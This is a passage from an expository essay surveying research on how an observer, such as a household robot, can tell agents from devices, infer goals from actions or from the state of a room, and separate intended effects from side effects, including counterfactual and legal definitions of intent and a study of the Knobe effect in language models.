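Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each device was a rule that chose the triangle's next move from its last move and whatever was in the square ahead. There were about 10¹⁴ such rules, before allowing for errors. Each agent had one balloon as its goal and usually took one of the best steps toward it.

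When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favored the device explanation by hundreds of millions to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favored the agent explanation by about 940 to 1. On another path, the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough. The odds still favored the agent explanation by nearly 100,000 to 1, because the balloon was hard to reach and the device explanation's simple rules fit the path even less well.

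As with any use of Bayes' rule, the result depends on which possibilities are on the lists. On one path, the triangle turned whenever it met a wall, and the device explanation came out much more probable. An observer might have said that the triangle wanted to avoid walls, but the list of goals included only balloons. On another path, the triangle seemed to change its mind and head for a different balloon. The agent explanation came out more probable only if agents could switch goals, as in Baker and colleagues' changing-goal model.

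When the triangle moved at random for 100 steps, the method gave a probability of 0.92 that it was a device, although both explanations fitted badly.

If the sensor log showed the window flapping with every gust, a device would be the better explanation. If the window had opened once, a minute after the pan burnt, and then stayed open, a person with a goal would be the better explanation. A motor that opens the window whenever the room gets too hot would be much like the thermostat, and the log alone might not be enough to tell whether a person or a motor opened the window.

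### Asking whether the behaviour would have changed

A rock that happens to be the right size can block a pipe perfectly without trying to stop the water. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to criticise methods that consider only what a system actually does, including the one in *Agents and Devices*. It also points out that when a system has only a few possible behaviours, a description of its behaviour in terms of a goal can't be much shorter than a direct description.

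They propose a causal test instead. A system is an agent if it would behave differently if its actions had different consequences and it could learn about the change. The rock would sit in the same place if the pipe were wider, but Mara would not open the window if she knew that doing so would let more smoke in from the street.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the square it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.70. If it chooses left, its chance is 0.30.

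An experimenter now moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. The two chances swap, and a mouse that wants cheese will start going left. It should also change direction if the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way. A clockwork mouse built to turn right would have looked just as clever before the change, but it would keep turning right afterwards.

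The test can also separate what the mouse wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. Suppose the experimenter stops the mouse's position from affecting whether it gets the cheese. The mouse then has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only because of the cheese.

Kenton and colleagues turned this into a procedure that changes how one part of a system works, holds the other parts fixed, and checks which decisions change in response. They proved that it correctly identifies agents and their decisions and goals under certain assumptions, including that every agent responds optimally. Its output also depends on which variables the observer includes. If the robot's model of the kitchen included the smoke alarm but not the baby, the robot would label keeping the alarm silent as Mara's final goal.

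The test gives an odd answer for the thermostat. An existing thermostat would behave the same way if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, so it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and the process that created it count as an agent together. This seems sensible for a motorised window, where the motor has no goal of its own under this test but the person who installed it had one.

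Inferring who acted is harder for a household robot when two agents want the same thing. The procedure assumes this doesn't happen, and when Kenton and colleagues applied it to a person and a robot with a shared goal, it wrongly treated them as a single agent.

The test is hard to apply in practice because it needs experiments, and the robot can't rerun the evening with a different window. It could instead look for natural variation in its records. If people in the house turn on the extractor fan when the window is stuck, and leave the window shut when there is smoke outside, whoever opens it is probably responding to what opening it does. A worn latch would fail just as often whether or not there was smoke outside. But other conditions may also differ between those evenings, and Kenton and colleagues left for future work the question of when observation alone is enough.

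### Scoring a sequence by its efficiency

If an AI has a record of someone's movements, it can look for signs that the person had a goal without first listing possible goals. *Distinguishing Between Intentional and Unintentional Sequences of Actions*, by Bonchek Dokow, Kaminka and Domshlak, assumes that people who want something usually take an efficient route to it. Someone with a goal should therefore keep getting further from where they started, while someone without one should drift back and forth.

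Their score is:

p = number of steps that increase the distance from the start ÷ total number of steps

Distance here means the fewest actions needed to get from the starting situation to the current one. In a video, it can be the distance across the floor. If Mara stands up, walks to the window, opens it and hooks it in place, every step takes her further from the starting situation, so the score is 1. If she paces the kitchen, the score will be about a half.

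Bonchek Dokow and colleagues compared the score with a 1995 experiment by the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff. He showed 18-month-old children an adult using unfamiliar toys, such as a dumbbell that comes apart and a loop that fits over a prong. Some children saw the adult succeed, and others saw only failed attempts, such as a hand slipping off the dumbbell. These two groups then completed the action about equally often. Children who saw the adult handle the toy in some other way, or saw nobody touch it, rarely completed the action.

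The researchers recreated two of the toys on a small grid and wrote out the movements by hand. The scores were as follows, with several numbers where there was more than one version:

| What the adult does | Dumbbell | Loop and prong |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | 1 | 1 |
| Tries and fails | 0.83, 0.92 | 1, 1 |
| Handles the toy in another way | 0.83 | 0.78, 0.78, 1 |
| Moves at random | 0.54 | 0.56 |
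| Does nothing | 0 | 0 |

Failed attempts score highly because they are efficient until something goes wrong. This helps an observer judge whether the person had a goal at all, but the observer can't tell from even a perfect score whether the person achieved it. In one failed attempt, the adult placed the loop beside the prong by the shortest route and scored a perfect 1. An observer who took the final position as the goal would wrongly conclude that the adult wanted the loop on the table.

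The score can also make unintentional movement look intentional. Random movement scores just above 0.5, so a cutoff of 0.5, which the researchers used to classify one of their videos, would count both random sequences as intentional. A steady physical process can score even higher. A window swinging open in the wind gets further from shut at every moment, so it scores 1. The observer therefore has to know already that it is watching something that can have goals. *Towards Computational Models of Intention Detection and Intention Prediction* (Bonchek-Dokow and Kaminka, 2013) adds a separate check for this before the efficiency score.

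Purposeful behaviour can also score badly. If distance is measured across the floor, someone who fetches a glass of water and returns to their chair spends half the trip getting closer to the start. Bonchek-Dokow and Kaminka exclude actions such as dancing and waving, where the movement itself is the point, and attempts to keep something as it is. The score could therefore pick up Mara's trip to the window but is poorly suited to identifying her reason for it, which was to keep the baby asleep. They also assume that the person's beliefs are true, so someone who walks in circles looking for a window key that isn't there may look aimless.

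The score is hard to check against human judgement. In a pilot study with surveillance videos, some viewers gave high ratings for intention to a person who seemed to be wandering about, explaining that the person clearly intended to pass the time. The researchers instead asked viewers to complete the sentence "The person intends to...", and treated disagreement among the answers as a sign that no clear intention was visible. The early results were preliminary and came from about a dozen videos. The 2013 paper reports experiments with more than 140 people on both this task and the prediction of particular goals. It reports that the model also gave high scores to sequences that people saw as intentional.

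### Working back from the present state

The robot in Mara's kitchen may have no recording of what she did, but it can still try to infer what happened from how the room looks. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for this, based on the observation that people have usually arranged the places they live in to suit themselves.

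In one example, Alice tells a household robot to go to a purple door. A vase is in the way, and she forgets to tell the robot not to break it. But Alice has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still intact. She has probably been avoiding it, so the robot should too.

The method extends inverse planning to cases where the observer has seen none of the actions. It considers every history that could have led to the present state and adds up their probabilities:

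P(present state | preferences) = Σ P(history | preferences)

Each history is a sequence of situations and actions that ends in the present state. Its probability depends on how likely Alice would be to choose each action if she had a given set of preferences, and on how likely each action would be to lead to the next situation. Alice chooses noisily, as in the softmax rule. The algorithm then searches for the preferences that best explain the present state, starting from a prior over what people might want.

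A simplified version of the vase example shows why this can work. Suppose Alice can cross the room by three equally short routes, one of which would break the vase. The vase has a two-thirds chance of surviving one crossing if she doesn't care about it, and will almost certainly survive if she does. After one crossing, an intact vase favours the explanation that she cares by only 1.5 to 1. After ten crossings, an indifferent Alice would have only about a 0.017 chance of missing it every time, so the odds are nearly 58 to 1 that she cares.

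Shah and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds against three alternatives. One robot simply followed its instructions. Another also avoided any change to the features of the room, and a third avoided changes that put future possibilities out of reach. The outcomes were:

| Situation | Instructions only | Avoid any change | Keep possibilities open | Infer from the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
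| Vase in the way | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Moving toy train in the way | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples to pick, no instructions | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, and the robot is told | Succeeds | Partly succeeds | Partly succeeds | Succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, and the robot is not told | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Vase far from Alice's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

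The toy train tests whether the robot can distinguish what Alice did from what would have happened without her. The train moves along its track by itself, so its position is not evidence of her preferences, and the algorithm learned to ignore it. The robot that avoided any change broke the train at once to stop it from moving. The algorithm needed information about how the train works to draw the right conclusion, just as Mara's robot needed information about the spring in the hook.

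In the apple example, the robot saw two apples in a basket that had started out empty. It inferred that Alice wanted apples picked, and it picked more. In the battery example, one battery was missing and the train was running. The algorithm inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, but also that she disliked having batteries around, because either preference would explain the missing battery. The robot still did the right thing, even though the second inference was wrong.

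The method failed when the vase was nowhere near Alice's route. She would have left it intact whether or not she cared about it, so its survival was not evidence that she cared, and the robot walked into it. The robot did better when it wasn't given Alice's starting position, because it then had to consider routes that would have taken her past the vase, and it learned to avoid the vase. In this case the robot treated the intact vase as stronger evidence than it was, but the mistake was a safe one.

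The observer also has to assume how long Alice has been acting. If it assumes too short a time, almost any preferences could explain the few actions she took. If it assumes too long a time, it still learns what to avoid but underestimates what she was trying to achieve. For example, if it assumes she took 100 steps and picked only two apples, it will conclude that she didn't want apples very much.

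These grid worlds were tiny, and the researchers supplied the rules of each world and the list of features that Alice might care about. The method also assumes that Alice was there and acting. In Mara's kitchen, the robot would have to add histories in which nobody touched the window and the latch failed, so it would again need to make the comparison at the start of this section.

A later paper, *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), describes the same inference by treating the state of a room as a choice people made from all the states they could have left it in. If a carpet shows no sign of wear, people have probably been walking around it, and a robot should do the same.

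Adding up every possible history quickly becomes impossible outside a small grid. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, sample plausible histories instead, by running a simulation backwards from the present. One learned model guesses which action came just before, and another guesses what the situation was before that action. The algorithm repeats this for a number of steps, and then:

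1. It simulates forwards from the reconstructed starting point, using its current guess about what the person wants.
2. It compares the forward and backward histories.
3. It adjusts its guess to make them more alike.

If the algorithm's current guess is that the person wants to break a vase, the person will break it in the forward simulation. The backward simulation can't include this, because the vase is intact now, so the algorithm lowers the value it assigns to broken vases.

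Lindner and colleagues tested this kind of inference with simulated bodies, including a two-legged "cheetah" balancing on its front leg. In some cases, the algorithm learned to reproduce a skill from a single moment of it. The data for that moment included each joint's speed as well as its position, which is much more information than a photograph would provide. The algorithm also needed a simulator, and the behaviour it imitated came from trained software, which acts more consistently than a person does.

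Both methods assume that the present state reflects what people want, but it often doesn't. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. A robot that inferred he wanted the mess might preserve it. The cold in Mara's kitchen could mislead a robot in the same way.

People seem to reconstruct events from physical traces. *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction* (Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger, 2022) presents a model that infers what someone probably did from evidence they left behind, such as a pile of cookie crumbs, and from that infers what they wanted. The model's predictions closely matched people's judgements.

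### How apparent intention affects judgements about causes

The robot has reasoned from an outcome to a person. People also reason in the other direction, using what someone seems to have intended to work out what caused an outcome. Suppose a child sees a parent press two buttons on a remote control and the television comes on. The child may conclude that both buttons were necessary, because otherwise the parent would have pressed only one.

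Teo and Ong (2021), in *Learning from Agentic Actions*, tested this by showing 171 people one of three animations each. In the first, a man walked up to a closed door, then pushed a blue box and a pink box. Nine seconds later, the door opened. In the second, a robot vacuum cleaner made the same movements. In the third, the man pushed the blue box and the vacuum cleaner pushed the pink one. The participants then rated how likely it was that each box, or some combination of them, had opened the door.

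People put more weight on what the more intentional agent did. Those who saw the man push both boxes were more likely to think that pushing the blue box and then the pink one had opened the door than those who saw the vacuum cleaner do it. When the man pushed the blue box and the vacuum cleaner pushed the pink one, people gave more credit to the blue box alone.

The difference between the man and the vacuum cleaner was small and barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). One reason may be that people saw the vacuum cleaner as fairly intentional too, rating it 5.66 out of 7 for intending to open the door, compared with 6.38 for the man. Ratings for "both boxes" in any order hardly differed between the three groups.

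Teo and Ong explain the pattern with a model that uses actions as evidence of what the person believes. Someone who wants a door open and pushes two boxes probably believes that both are needed, and if they know how the door works, they are probably right. This model matched the ratings for the man very closely. A model that ignored intention fitted the ratings for the vacuum cleaner much less well, again perhaps because people didn't see it as just a machine.

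A robot could learn a lot about a house in this way, but only from people who understand how the house works. If Mara opens the window and flaps a tea towel under the smoke alarm, the robot may reasonably infer that both actions help to keep the alarm quiet. But if the alarm's battery is dead and she doesn't know it, neither action makes any difference, and the robot will have learned something false from her.

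## Telling an intended effect from a side effect or an accident

Once the robot has concluded that Mara opened the window, it still has to work out which effects she intended. Opening the window cleared the smoke and chilled the room. Watching her do it on more smoky winter evenings wouldn't help, because both effects would occur every time. In *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models*, Compagno (2024) calls this the "fundamental problem" of inferring ends: someone could know every effect of an action and still not know which of them was the reason for it.

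The usual solution is a counterfactual test, based on what the person would have done if things had been different. A person intended an effect if another action would have been just as good for them had the effect been guaranteed anyway. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) give the example of Alice, who waters her plants. She would not want to water them if they were going to grow anyway, so when she waters them, she intends to make them grow.

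To apply the test to Mara, suppose that a silent alarm is worth 10 to her, a cold kitchen costs her 2, and getting up costs her 1. Opening the window is then worth 7 and staying in her chair is worth 0. These numbers are invented. The test adds one effect at a time to the option of staying seated:

| What would happen even if she stayed seated | Value of staying seated | Value of opening the window | Was the effect intended? |
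|---|---|---|---|
| The smoke clears, so the alarm stays silent | 10 | 7 | Yes |
| The alarm stays silent, though the smoke remains | 10 | 7 | Yes |
| The kitchen gets cold | −2 | 7 | No |

Mara would stay in her chair if the smoke were going to clear or the alarm were going to stop on its own, but she would still have to open the window if the kitchen were going to get cold anyway.

The robot doesn't know what Mara values, so it has to combine the test with inverse planning. In the earlier heating control example, it put the probability that she wanted a cooler room at 0.17. The cold would pass the test only if she had that goal, so 0.17 is also the probability that she meant to chill the room.

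Now suppose that Mara was watering a plant on the windowsill and knocked the latch with her elbow, opening the window. She would have stayed seated if the plant were going to get its water anyway, so she intended to water it. The open window was an accident, even if she was delighted to have the smoke gone, because she expected the window to stay shut while she watered the plant. The test should therefore guarantee only the outcomes she expected her action to bring about. If it also guaranteed the open window, it would wrongly count that outcome as intended, since she would have preferred staying seated with the smoke gone to watering the plant.

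### Defining intention with causal models

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, express this idea mathematically. They represent a person's beliefs as a set of causal models, each with a probability. A causal model is a list of variables, such as "smoke" and "alarm", with equations for how they affect each other. They also give the person a utility function, which assigns a value to each possible outcome. The expected utility (EU) of an action is the average value of its outcomes across the models, weighted by the models' probabilities.

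In their definition, a person intended an action if they did it, could have done something else, and expected nothing else to be better. The person intended to affect a set of variables O by doing action a if some alternative a′ satisfies:

EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, with O fixed at the values it would have had under a)

No smaller part of O may be enough to satisfy this.

The definition uses a set of variables because people can have several reasons for acting. In one example, Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch, and he gains 50 units of utility from each death. If only one of them were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill the other, so testing one death at a time would imply that he intended neither. If both were going to die anyway, he would have no reason to plant it, so he intended both deaths. If he wanted only Rufus dead, knowing that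 Rufus would die anyway would be enough to remove his reason, and the rule against unnecessary variables would leave Sibella's death out of the set.

The result also depends on which alternatives the observer considers. If the robot compares opening the window with doing nothing, it will conclude that Mara wanted the smoke gone. If it compares it with running the noisy extractor fan, which also clears smoke, the only difference is the noise, so it will conclude that she wanted quiet. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let the observer choose this reference set. They suggest using the default action, which is often to do nothing, and sometimes adding the action society would consider right. They accept that people may disagree about the choice.

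A person can intend to affect something without intending the result. A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung intends to affect whether the patient lives, but if the operation goes wrong and the patient dies, the surgeon did not intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add that the intended outcome must be the best one for the person among those they think possible.

The rule against unnecessary variables has the awkward consequence that an outcome a person wanted may not count as intended. Suppose Mara dislikes smoky air as well as the alarm, so that clear air and silence are worth 5 each to her, and the cold and effort of opening the window take away 3. Opening it is again worth 7. If silence were guaranteed, staying seated would be worth only 5, so she would still open the window. If clear air were guaranteed, the alarm would also be silent and staying seated would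 be worth 10, so she would stay seated. Guaranteeing clear air is therefore enough to change her choice, and the definition implies that she did not intend to keep the alarm silent.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss the same problem using the example of a student who studies both for good grades and for the job that the grades will bring. They solve it by adding a separate variable for the student's sense of accomplishment. The equivalent for Mara would be a variable for breathing comfortably. This works only if the observer knows that the variable is missing.

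### Legal requirements and oblique intent

Ashton built a definition from criminal law. A person directly intended a result if they could have acted otherwise, were capable of observing or inferring the result, foresaw that their action could cause it, and aimed at it. These conditions depend on what the person believed when they acted, so it doesn't matter whether they succeeded. Someone who plants a fake bomb, believing it is real, still intends an explosion.

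A person can intend an outcome even when it is unlikely. Ashton gives the example of an assassin who shoots from so far away that they will probably miss. If the shot kills the target, the assassin intended to kill, because otherwise people could attempt long shots with impunity. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner are less comfortable saying that people intend unlikely outcomes, and think it more natural to say that someone with a lottery ticket hopes to win than that they intend to.

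Ashton requires an aim, but when the aim is unclear, he lets the observer infer it from the fact that the person could have done something less likely to cause the result. That inference is reasonable when someone points a loaded gun at a person's head and fires. But Mara could have stayed in her chair, which was less likely to chill the kitchen, so read literally, this clause would count the cold as directly intended. An observer that relied on the clause alone would classify most foreseen side effects as goals.

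Oblique intent is the legal category for side effects that are virtually certain. In the standard example, a plane's owner plants a bomb on it to collect the insurance. The owner does not want to kill the passengers, and would plant the bomb even if they were going to die anyway. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, shows that the deaths do not count as directly intended under two counterfactual definitions, including Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's. He extends both definitions to cover oblique intent.

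In Ashton's definition, a person obliquely intends a side effect if they are almost certain that it will follow either from the action or from the action's success. Suppose someone plants a bomb for a purpose other than killing, and the bomb has a one in ten chance of exploding. Deaths are unlikely, but they are almost certain if the plan works, so the person obliquely intends them. If the definition covered only side effects that were almost certain to follow from the action, the person could avoid a charge of attempted murder by using a less reliable bomb.

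There is also an exception for people trying to prevent the harm. A father trapped in a burning house might throw his child out of a window, knowing that the fall will cause serious injuries but that the fire would kill the child. Ashton reports the legal scholar J. C. Smith's view that someone whose purpose is to avoid a result cannot obliquely intend it.

Mara was almost certain that opening the window would chill the kitchen, so she obliquely intended the cold. A robot that treated the cold as one of her goals might try to preserve it, so the robot should distinguish direct from oblique intent. People make a similar distinction when they judge harm. According to *MoCa* (2023), which compares human and language-model judgements, people generally find an action more permissible when the harm is a side effect than when it is a means to an end.

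An AI that represents intentions in formal logic can mistake side effects for intended effects because of its rules of inference. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) describes logics in which a person who intends one thing is also treated as intending its consequences or equivalent descriptions of it, even when they don't. Modeling the person's knowledge as imperfect doesn't solve this, because Mara knew the room would get cold but didn't intend it.

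### Outcomes that the action did not affect

Ward and colleagues based their definition of intention on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's but found two faults in the earlier one. It can imply that someone intended an outcome they could not influence, and it can leave out the outcome that was their reason for acting.

Their example is an algorithm that recommends videos and gets a reward when the user watches. It can match the user's taste or show something addictive, and either will keep the user watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which gives the algorithm its highest reward, although it can't make the user fall asleep. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition treats the best possible outcome as the intended one, so it implies that the algorithm intended the user to "watch" while asleep and did not intend the ordinary viewing that its recommendations produced.

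Ward and colleagues correct this by making intentions specific to a setting. A setting is one way that chance events might turn out. The test now guarantees certain outcomes in certain settings, and it may not include any unnecessary outcomes or settings. If the user would have fallen asleep whatever the algorithm recommended, guaranteeing that outcome changes nothing, so the definition leaves it out. Similarly, if a draught had cleared Mara's kitchen just before she reached the window, she would not have cleared the smoke intentionally that evening, even though she was trying to.

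They prove that under their definition, a person intentionally causes an outcome only if the action causes it in that person's own model of the world. This excludes the latch that Mara knocked with her elbow. They keep the earlier treatment of multiple reasons. In the example, someone gives to charity to help people, look good and pay less tax, and gets an unwanted newsletter as a side effect. They also keep the rule against unnecessary variables, so their definition probably has the same trouble with the student's grades and job.

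### Testing for intention through behaviour

The definitions so far are subjective, because they depend on what the person believes and values. Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition that an observer can use without knowing either. The observer holds an outcome fixed and checks whether the agent changes what it does. If so, the agent intended the outcome, subject to the same rules about settings and unnecessary variables. This is similar to Kenton and colleagues' test for agency, but it identifies which particular outcomes are intended.

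The two definitions agree under two conditions. The agent must choose the best available option after every change that the observer could make to the environment. It must also choose the alternative when that is exactly as good as its original action, so Mara would stay in her chair if opening the window gained her nothing. The first condition rules out an agent that mistakenly changes its behaviour after the observer fixes an outcome, even though its original action is still strictly better.

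People often act out of habit when the action is no longer needed. If Mara always opens the window after burning something, she may do so even when the extractor fan has already cleared the air, and an observer using the behavioural test would miss her reason for opening it. She might also change her behaviour because the phone rang, and the observer would wrongly attribute the change to whatever they had fixed.

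Ward and colleagues applied the behavioural test to earlier results from CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin while avoiding obstacles. One agent had learned by trial and error in levels where the coin was always at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it still travelled to the end of the level. Getting the coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for its behaviour, although it had behaved like an agent that wanted coins during training. Another agent, trained with coins in many different places, stopped heading for the end when the coin was nearby, so it did intend to get the coin. A complete test would also have checked combinations of outcomes, but there were too many to check.

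The method was also tried on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, by adding a sentence to the prompt saying that an outcome was already guaranteed. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. This suggests GPT-4 gave the first answer in order to get the user to seek help.

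In another experiment, Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit and stopped when the user mentioned a banana, but continued when the user mentioned an apple. By the behavioural test, it intended the user to say "banana" but not "apple".

Their last example shows how the test can mislead. A user asked GPT-4 to translate a French text containing instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had wanted the user to learn how to make explosives. But the added sentence may have done more than guarantee that the user had this knowledge. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named C-4. Alternatively, it may have recognised them all along, and the remark may have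 made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

This problem affects any test that works by telling the subject something. The GPT-4 examples are also single conversations, in which the researchers judged for themselves whether the meaning of the answer had changed. They show how to use the test but not how often it is right. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proposes a way to gather more evidence about a past action. The method generates scenarios similar to the original and looks for evidence of intention in all of them, adding more until the evidence is strong enough or the number of scenarios reaches a set limit.

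### Finding intended effects in data

As with the test for agency, the robot would have to rely on records of other evenings instead of experiments. Compagno explains how such records could provide evidence of Mara's intentions. He starts with a causal model of an action's effects, then looks for cases of "interference", in which something blocked one of those effects. If people stop doing the action when they can no longer get the effect, it was probably among their reasons for acting.

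His example is a model in which playing sport makes people lose weight, become fit, live longer and win medals. In an ordinary causal experiment, researchers would stop people from playing and find that they win fewer medals. With interference, researchers would instead ban people from competitions and check whether they still play. The prospect of winning medals can be a reason to play sport, even though medals do not cause people to play.

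An observer who guesses at an intended effect can be wrong in three ways, because three kinds of effect can be confused with it. Suppose the robot guesses that Mara opens the window to keep the alarm silent:

- A further effect comes after the guessed one. Mara may care about silence only because it lets the baby sleep. The robot can look at evenings when the baby was away. If she opened the window just as often, the baby's sleep was probably not her reason.
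- A mediating effect comes between the action and the guessed one. Mara may simply want the smoke out. The robot can't separate these by blocking the smoke from clearing, because that would set off the alarm too. It can look at evenings when a faulty alarm was sounding whatever she did. If she still opened the window, her reason was probably the smoke.
- A parallel effect lies on another branch. Mara may want a cooler kitchen. The robot can look at evenings when the heating kept the room warm despite the open window.

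Records can be misleading when something else influences both the action and the effect. Age, for example, may affect both how much sport people play and whether they win medals, so Compagno would compare people of similar ages. The robot would likewise need to compare evenings with similar weather and smoke levels.

Compagno illustrates the method with small made-up tables and does not test it on real data. Blocking just one effect is also hard. In his own example, he imagines forcing people to smoke to stop them from living longer, but smoking would also make them less fit. The method can also miss an intended effect when people have more than one reason for acting. An athlete who loves both medals and fitness might keep training after a ban from competitions, and the observer would wrongly conclude that medals never mattered. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's rule about sets of outcomes can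 handle such cases in principle, but the robot would need records of evenings on which several effects failed at once.

### Deviant causal chains

Donald Davidson describes a climber who is tempted to save himself by letting go of the rope that holds his companion. The impulse upsets him so much that he lets go by accident. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, in which wanting an outcome helps to cause it but the person doesn't bring it about intentionally.

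In another well-known case, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner credit to the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, a nephew is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He gets so agitated about the plan that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. He wanted his uncle dead, and his plan led to the death, but he did not kill him intentionally.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition correctly implies that the nephew did not intend the action, because he had no reason to think that the pedestrian was his uncle and, given what he believed, would have preferred not to hit anyone. Ward and colleagues reach the same conclusion by representing the pedestrian and the uncle as separate people in the nephew's causal model.

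These solutions depend on the nephew not knowing that the pedestrian is his uncle. Suppose he recognises his uncle in the road, and the shock makes him lose control of the car. Hitting the pedestrian now gives him exactly what he wants, so the calculation would count it as intentional unless the observer adds that he had no choice at that moment. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner deal with Davidson's climber in this way. The answer seems right, but it depends on judging that the nephew was no longer choosing, and the definition gives the observer no way to judge that.

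The same goes for Mara's elbow. If she had wanted the window open, knocking the latch would have been as good a way as any to open it, so the robot has to know that she didn't choose to do it. But it doesn't need to settle this to decide what to do. If the kitchen is full of smoke, she probably wants the window left open whether or not she meant to open it.

### Effects that are hard to separate from the means

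The counterfactual test assumes that the observer can imagine guaranteeing one effect without the other, which is difficult when the two are almost the same event. In the trolley problem, a thought experiment, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a version in which the side track loops back to the five, but the body of a man standing on it would stop the trolley.

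Whether the person who pulled the lever intended to kill the man depends on the variables in the causal model. If the model has separate variables for hitting him and for his death, the person intended to hit him but not to kill him, because they needed the collision and would have pulled the lever even if he could have survived it. If the model has only one variable, for his death, then his death stops the trolley and the person intended it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that the single variable is appropriate if the person can't imagine hitting the man without killing him.

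The conclusion therefore depends on which effects the observer's model treats as separate. Smoke leaves Mara's kitchen because air from outside replaces it. If the robot's model has a single variable for "cold air replaces smoky air", the test will imply that she intended to let in the cold. If it has separate variables for the exchange of air and the temperature, the test will imply that she intended only the exchange. The second model is better here because on a warm night the same act would have cleared the smoke without chilling anyone. An observer can often check whether two effects should be separated by looking for a situation in which one happens without the other. It is much harder to find a situation in which a trolley hits a man without harming him.

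### The Knobe effect

People classify side effects less consistently than these definitions do. The best-known evidence is the Knobe effect, named after the philosopher Joshua Knobe. In the standard story, a chief executive starts a programme that will raise profits and also affect the environment. He says he doesn't care about the environment and just wants profits. When the programme harms the environment, people tend to say he harmed it intentionally, but when it helps, they tend to say he did not help it intentionally. Under the counterfactual test, the effect is a side effect in both cases, because he would have started the programme anyway.

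*Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) looked for the same pattern in three language models. It used 80 short scenarios, half with a harmful side effect and half with a helpful one. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing it will kill babies and not caring. Each model rated each scenario 283 times, scoring how intentional the side effect was from 0 to 10.

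The researchers tested each model before and after fine-tuning, the extra training that makes a model follow instructions and give answers people prefer. For comparison, they used ratings from an earlier study in which 22 people judged 20 of the scenarios.

| | Harmful side effect | Helpful side effect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before fine-tuning | 5.59 | 5.35 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
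| Mistral 7B, before | 3.61 | 3.55 | 0.06 |
| Mistral 7B, after | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Gemma 2 9B, before | 4.76 | 4.25 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 2 9B, after | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |
| People | 7.62 | 4.47 | 3.15 |

Fine-tuning widened the gap in every model, but only Gemma's ended up wider than the human one. In a larger, 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma, the gap grew from 0.39 to 6.07. The three fine-tuned models in the table also rated helpful side effects as more intentional than people did. A robot that used one of them to infer goals would therefore be too likely to treat both kinds of side effect as intended. These models are fairly small, and the study does not show whether the largest current ones behave the same way.

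Raimondi and colleagues then replaced the activity in one layer of each fine-tuned model with the activity from the same layer before fine-tuning. In the best layer, this reduced the gap to 0.00 in Llama and Mistral and 0.03 in Gemma. Accuracy on four general tests fell by no more than about 1.5 percentage points on average. Before fine-tuning, the models hardly distinguished between harmful and helpful cases, so the change may just have made them less sensitive to what happened in the story, although Raimondi and colleagues present it as removing a bias.

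The Knobe effect is not obviously a bias. *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2026) describes a theory in which people who see suffering infer that someone intended it, and infer more intention from bad outcomes than from good ones. On that account, the badness of the outcome distorts people's judgement of the executive's mind, which was the same in both stories.

Alternatively, people may be using the word "intentionally" correctly, and it may mean more than "as a goal". The harm gave the executive a reason to stop, which he disregarded, while the benefit gave him no such reason. Courts similarly hold people responsible for harms they knew would follow, so perhaps ordinary people have a concept much like oblique intent.

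Both explanations predict the same gap in ratings, so the ratings can't show which is right. It would be better to ask people whether the executive would still have started the programme if the environment were going to suffer anyway. Those who answered "no" would be mistaken about his goals, while those who answered "yes" but still called the harm intentional would be using "intentional" in a broader sense. Most would probably answer "yes", since he says outright that he cares only about profits.

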